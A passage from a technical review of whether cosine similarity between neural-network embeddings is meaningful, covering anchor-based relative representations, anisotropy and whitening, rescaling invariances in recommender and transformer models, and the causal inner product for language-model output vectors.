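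Mahner and colleagues choose the number of dimensions by testing how well a model with each candidate number predicts similarities left out of the fit. They applied the method to human judgements, brain recordings, word associations and the image network CLIP, and found between 2 and 268 dimensions per dataset. The dimensions for CLIP included colours and whether something is alive. On the datasets with few missing values, the dimensions explained a median of 88% of the variation in similarity.

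One test used the words that people associate with 8,647 cue words. Only 1.27% of word pairs had a positive association. The recovered dimensions predicted separate ratings of the words, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. This is good evidence that the dimensions capture something about meaning.

In simulations, the method recovered the true dimensions less accurately when each item used many of them, so it works least well on strongly distributed codes. For network activations with negative values, it replaces cosine with a similarity that falls off nonlinearly with distance. The resulting dimensions are not necessarily directions in the network's activation space.

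### Describing items by their cosines to anchors

Training the same network twice from different random weights often produces embeddings that are nearly rotated copies of each other. Comparing them coordinate by coordinate is then useless. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace the coordinates with cosines. They choose a list of reference items, called anchors, and describe item $x$ by

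$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_2}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_m})\big),$$

where $e_x$ is its embedding and $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are the anchors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the space does not change this list. Adding a constant vector to every embedding does.

"Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication" compares word2vec and fastText on about 20,000 English words that appear in both. It replaces each word's original vector with a list of the word's cosines with 300 random anchor words. The original vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01 across the two spaces, while the anchor-based vectors had 0.86. The 0.86 alone would be weak evidence, since two lists of mostly positive cosines have a positive cosine anyway. But a word's anchor-based vector in one space was also usually closer to the same word's vector in the other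 space than to any other word's. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 means that the correct word always came first.

The match was far from exact at a finer level. The average overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces was 0.34 to 0.39, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct words across the two lists. That corresponds to roughly five or six shared neighbours out of ten.

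Moschella and colleagues also used the anchors to connect one network's encoder to another's decoder without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how this works across languages when translations can serve as matching anchors.

An anchor-based code represents each word as a pattern over all the anchors, so it is not localist for concepts, even though each coordinate has a simple name, such as "similarity to Paris". A high value for Paris does not show whether the word is similar because it names a capital, a place in France or a large city. If the anchors span the space and their cosines with one another are known, the list of similarities preserves the full direction of $e_x$.

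### When most embeddings point the same way

Whether a cosine is large depends on the number of dimensions, $d$. The typical cosine of random directions is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.058 for $d = 300$ and 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore unremarkable in the smaller space but more than six standard deviations from zero in the larger one. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) derives the same formula for vectors with independent coordinates that average zero. Real embeddings often violate both conditions.

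Anisotropy is the concentration of embeddings around a few directions. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports an extreme case in GPT-2, an early language model, where two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996. *The False Resonance* (2026) reports cosines between 0.92 and 0.98 for random pairs of speech recordings, using a network meant to represent emotions.

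A large component common to all embeddings can produce such numbers. Suppose each embedding is the sum of the same vector $\mu$ and an individual part, where all individual parts have the same length and are orthogonal to $\mu$. If unrelated items have a cosine of 0.996, two items whose individual parts have a cosine of $c$ have a total cosine of

$$0.996 + 0.004\,c.$$

Similarities that originally ranged from −1 to 1 now range from 0.992 to 1. Their order stays the same in this idealised case, and subtracting the average embedding (centring) restores the original range.

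In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in a Pythia language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the image network DINOv2. This confirms that centring removed the common component, but it does not show that the centres are now evenly spread, because any $n$ vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average cosine of exactly $-1/(n-1)$, even if they all lie along one line.

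Centring does not correct uneven variance. In GPT-2, a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance. If the remaining 59% were spread evenly and independently over the other 767 coordinates, the large coordinate would typically contribute about 19 times as much to the dot product of two centred vectors as all the others combined. The cosine would then mostly show whether two sentences have the same sign on that coordinate.

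Parupudi tested how much this matters, using 19 text encoders, 19 similarity measures and seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity. An encoder counted as crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. The scores are rank correlations with the labels.

| | Ten well-spread encoders | Nine crowded encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with cosine | 0.602 | 0.324 |
| Average gain from the best alternative measure | 0.001 | 0.055 |
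| Score with cosine after removing the ten directions with the most variance | About 0.588 | 0.417 |

For the crowded encoders, removing those ten directions eliminated 87% of the alternatives' advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated only 10%. This is strong evidence that the dominant directions cause much of that advantage, although removing them also removes any other information they hold. The advantage also tended to be larger when the largest coordinate held a greater share of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

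A model's training method was a less reliable guide to how well cosine works than the spread of its embeddings. E5-Mistral was trained with a cosine-based objective, but its embeddings are crowded together and other measures work better on them. Cosine works about as well as any other measure on a multilingual version of BERT, which had no such training but has well-spread embeddings.

The best alternatives to cosine on crowded encoders compare the rank order of the two vectors' coordinates or add up the absolute differences between corresponding coordinates. They work well partly because a single coordinate holds so much of the variance, and ranking limits that coordinate's influence to one rank among hundreds. Rotating the embeddings would change these measures but not the cosines, and might remove this advantage.

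Whitening is a more thorough correction than centring. It rescales the space so that variance is equal in every direction. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes it for tests that measure social bias by comparing cosines between groups of words, because uneven variance could make the bias look larger or smaller than it is.

Corrections to cosine similarity can also create errors. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines studies that use rising cosines as evidence that texts are becoming more alike. Text length also affects cosines, and centring does not fully remove this effect. Texts close to the average have short vectors after centring. Scaling these vectors to length 1 magnifies small differences, so a group of very typical texts can seem more varied than it is. In one collection of stories, this reversed a real effect. The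 paper recommends comparing texts of similar length and using squared distances from the group's average, without rescaling.

### Rescaling dimensions without changing predictions

Even in a well-spread space, the cosines may not be a property of what the model has learned. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for recommender systems that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their embeddings. One can multiply a coordinate by any number in all the item vectors and divide it by the same number in all the user vectors. The predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change:

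| Change to the first coordinate of the items | First item | Second item | User | Predicted scores | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0.67, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Divided by 3 | (0.33, 1) | (0.33, −1) | (6, 1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on its objective. Let $X$ be the table of which users have used which items. The model approximates it by $XAB^\top$, where the rows of $XA$ are the user embeddings and the rows of $B$ are the item embeddings. Steck and colleagues compare two penalties on large weights:

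$$\lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda\big(\lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2\big).$$

Rescaling the coordinates does not change the penalty on the product $AB^\top$, so the training objective does not determine their scale. Penalising users and items separately does fix the scale. If a coordinate has total squared size $p^2$ for users and $q^2$ for items, rescaling it by $c$ changes the penalty to $p^2c^2 + q^2/c^2$, which is smallest when the two parts are equal. The cosines are then unique, since only rotations remain and these do not change cosines. Steck and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether these cosines are also the best measure of similarity.

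Their most striking case is a model with as many dimensions as items and a penalty on the product. One permitted rescaling makes all the items orthogonal to each other, as in a code with a separate unit for each item, or a rotation of such a code. Other rescalings give similar items positive cosines. Two models with identical predictions can therefore appear to encode items differently, one using a separate direction for each item and the other building items from shared attributes.

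"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" also reports a simulation with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. With 50-dimensional embeddings, different rescalings produced very different cosines between the same items. The paper predicts similar or worse problems in deep networks, but its proofs cover only linear models.

### How far unit-length training solves the problem

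Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but argues that the fault lies in using cosines on a model trained with ordinary dot products. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate usually breaks that requirement, so the freedom disappears. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because by then the arbitrary scales have already affected their directions. For vectors of length 1,

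$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(u, v)),$$

so cosine and ordinary distance always agree on an item's nearest neighbours.

However, the proof that unit length rules out rescaling the coordinates has a gap. If the words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" are encoded by two equally strong attributes, each vector has the form $(\pm 1, \pm 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ turns "king" into (0.87, −0.5) and "queen" into (0.87, 0.5). All four vectors still have length 1, but the cosine between "king" and "queen" has changed from 0 to 0.5. Bouhsine assumes that each coordinate's effect on the length must be zero, but here the effects of the two coordinates cancel.

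The argument does work if the items are varied enough. Suppose a rescaling multiplies coordinate $i$ by $t_i$. To keep item $b$ at length 1, it must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (t_i^2 - 1)\, b_i^2 = 0.$$

This gives one linear equation per item in the $k$ unknowns $t_i$. If the items' vectors of squared coordinates span all $k$ dimensions, the only solution is $t_i = 1$ for every $i$. A varied collection of at least $k$ items usually meets this condition. The condition always fails when $k > 1$ and every item has the same squared coordinates.

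Ruling out all invertible matrices except rotations and reflections takes more items. For a matrix $M$, the condition becomes $b^\top(M^\top M - I)\,b = 0$, and the symmetric matrix $M^\top M - I$ has $k(k+1)/2$ independent entries. With 50 dimensions, there are 1,275 entries, so requiring unit length for 1,000 items, the number in the simulation by Steck and colleagues, would still allow other matrices. With 300 dimensions, there are about 45,000 entries.

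Training that compares items with one another by cosine avoids the problem more directly, because changing the cosines changes the training error. This applies to many sentence encoders, but less directly to networks such as CLIP, whose training compares images with captions but not with other images. Even when training determines the cosines uniquely, they may be a poor guide to meaning, as in E5-Mistral.

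### Invertible changes at different places in a network

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the objection from rescaling to every invertible matrix $D$. If the next step multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, then

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) = Wh.$$

One can therefore transform the activations in any invertible way and undo the change in the next layer. Cain did this in a small network that classifies handwritten digits and another that classifies photographs. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activations changed by an average of 0.13 in the first network and 0.05 in the second. In both networks, each item kept about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

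The proof holds only if the next step is linear. It also allows changes that the original architecture could not produce. For example, a ReLU layer outputs no negative numbers, but multiplying its output by $D$ can introduce some. Cain inserted the matrices after training, so the experiment shows that predictions do not determine cosines, but not that training would produce such different versions.

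Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, therefore ask which changes to the vectors at each place in a network leave its output the same. In attention, a model compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a query vector from one and a key vector from the other. Multiplying all of an attention head's queries by any invertible matrix, and its keys by the inverse transpose of that matrix, leaves these dot products the same. Many models also encode token positions by rotating pairs of coordinates. This allows fewer changes, but one can still rescale each pair separately, which changes the cosines.

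| Vectors | Changes that can leave the model's output the same | Effect on cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Rotations, apart from complications in the normalisation steps | None |
| Neurons with a ReLU | Reordering the neurons, or multiplying each by a positive number | Rescaling can change them |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix, or separate rotations and rescalings of coordinate pairs | Can change them |
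| Output vectors of tokens | Any invertible matrix, with a compensating change to the final activation vectors | Can change them |

The neuron axes are special, but their relative scales are arbitrary, because $\text{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $c$. Angles in the residual stream, however, are not arbitrary, because a general stretch would change the model's computation. It would scale the lengths of vectors by different factors, and the normalisation steps divide by those lengths.

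KeyDiff, for example, saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with one another. Yao and colleagues point out that it could discard different tokens in two models that always give the same output, though they do not question that it works in practice. The cosines are facts about one trained network, and one would have to repeat the training to know whether they hold beyond it.

A similar difficulty arises when researchers compare a probe's weights $w$ with an offset $v$ between activations, both of which are often called directions. If the activations change from $h$ to $Ah$, the offset becomes $Av$, and the weights must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readout. This change preserves the dot product of the weights and the offset but generally changes their cosine similarity.

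The results of Steck and colleagues, Bouhsine, and Cain hold under different conditions. Steck and colleagues' result applies when the training objective depends only on the product of the two sets of embeddings. Bouhsine's requires training with unit-length embeddings and a varied set of items. Cain's assumes that the next step is linear and that nothing else restricts the form of the activations. None of these results shows that cosines in the residual stream are arbitrary.

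### The causal inner product

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* points out that one can transform the output vectors of tokens by any invertible matrix, and the final activation vectors by its inverse transpose, without changing the model's probabilities. This is because the probabilities depend only on dot products between output vectors and final activation vectors. The transformation can change the dot product between two output vectors, so the ordinary dot product between them has no special status. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) propose a different dot product for output vectors in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

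Park and colleagues start from causally separable concepts, which can vary independently of each other. For example, a word can be English or French whether it refers to a man or a woman. They require the directions for such concepts to be orthogonal. An inner product with this property is called a causal inner product, and they estimate it with

$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b,$$

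where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

The formula does solve the problem of arbitrary coordinates. If one multiplies every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and

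$$(Aa)^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} (Ab) = a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b.$$

Two models that differ only in this way therefore have the same causal inner products, but these inner products depend on the list of tokens used to compute $\Sigma$.

The link to causal separability is less well supported. Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal does not single out one inner product, because rescaling the space along orthogonal concept directions keeps them orthogonal. Using the covariance is therefore an additional choice. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also objects that the orthogonality Park and colleagues observe occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not.

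Whitening makes this objection more serious. After whitening, the average squared cosine between the vocabulary's vectors is about $1/d$, as it is for random directions, provided that the vectors have similar lengths and greatly outnumber the $d$ dimensions. This follows from the equal variances that whitening produces, whatever the words mean. Near-orthogonality between separable concepts is therefore informative only if concepts that are not separable have clearly larger cosines under the same procedure.

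In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the particular directions in $\Sigma$ matter. They transferred concept directions from one language to another in 17 language models, using four pairs of languages. Transfer after whitening with $\Sigma$ beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, compared with 51.0% for a fake covariance matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random directions. The real directions gave no advantage. But whitening hardly helped on this task, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the causal inner product correctly identifies independent concepts.

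The same study found a more specific reason why ordinary cosines might miss concepts. In 13 of the 17 models, concept directions in the activations were more aligned with the low-variance directions of $\Sigma$ than random directions were. Whitening amplifies these directions, including any noise in them, so it could make differences between concepts easier to see even if causal separability plays no role.
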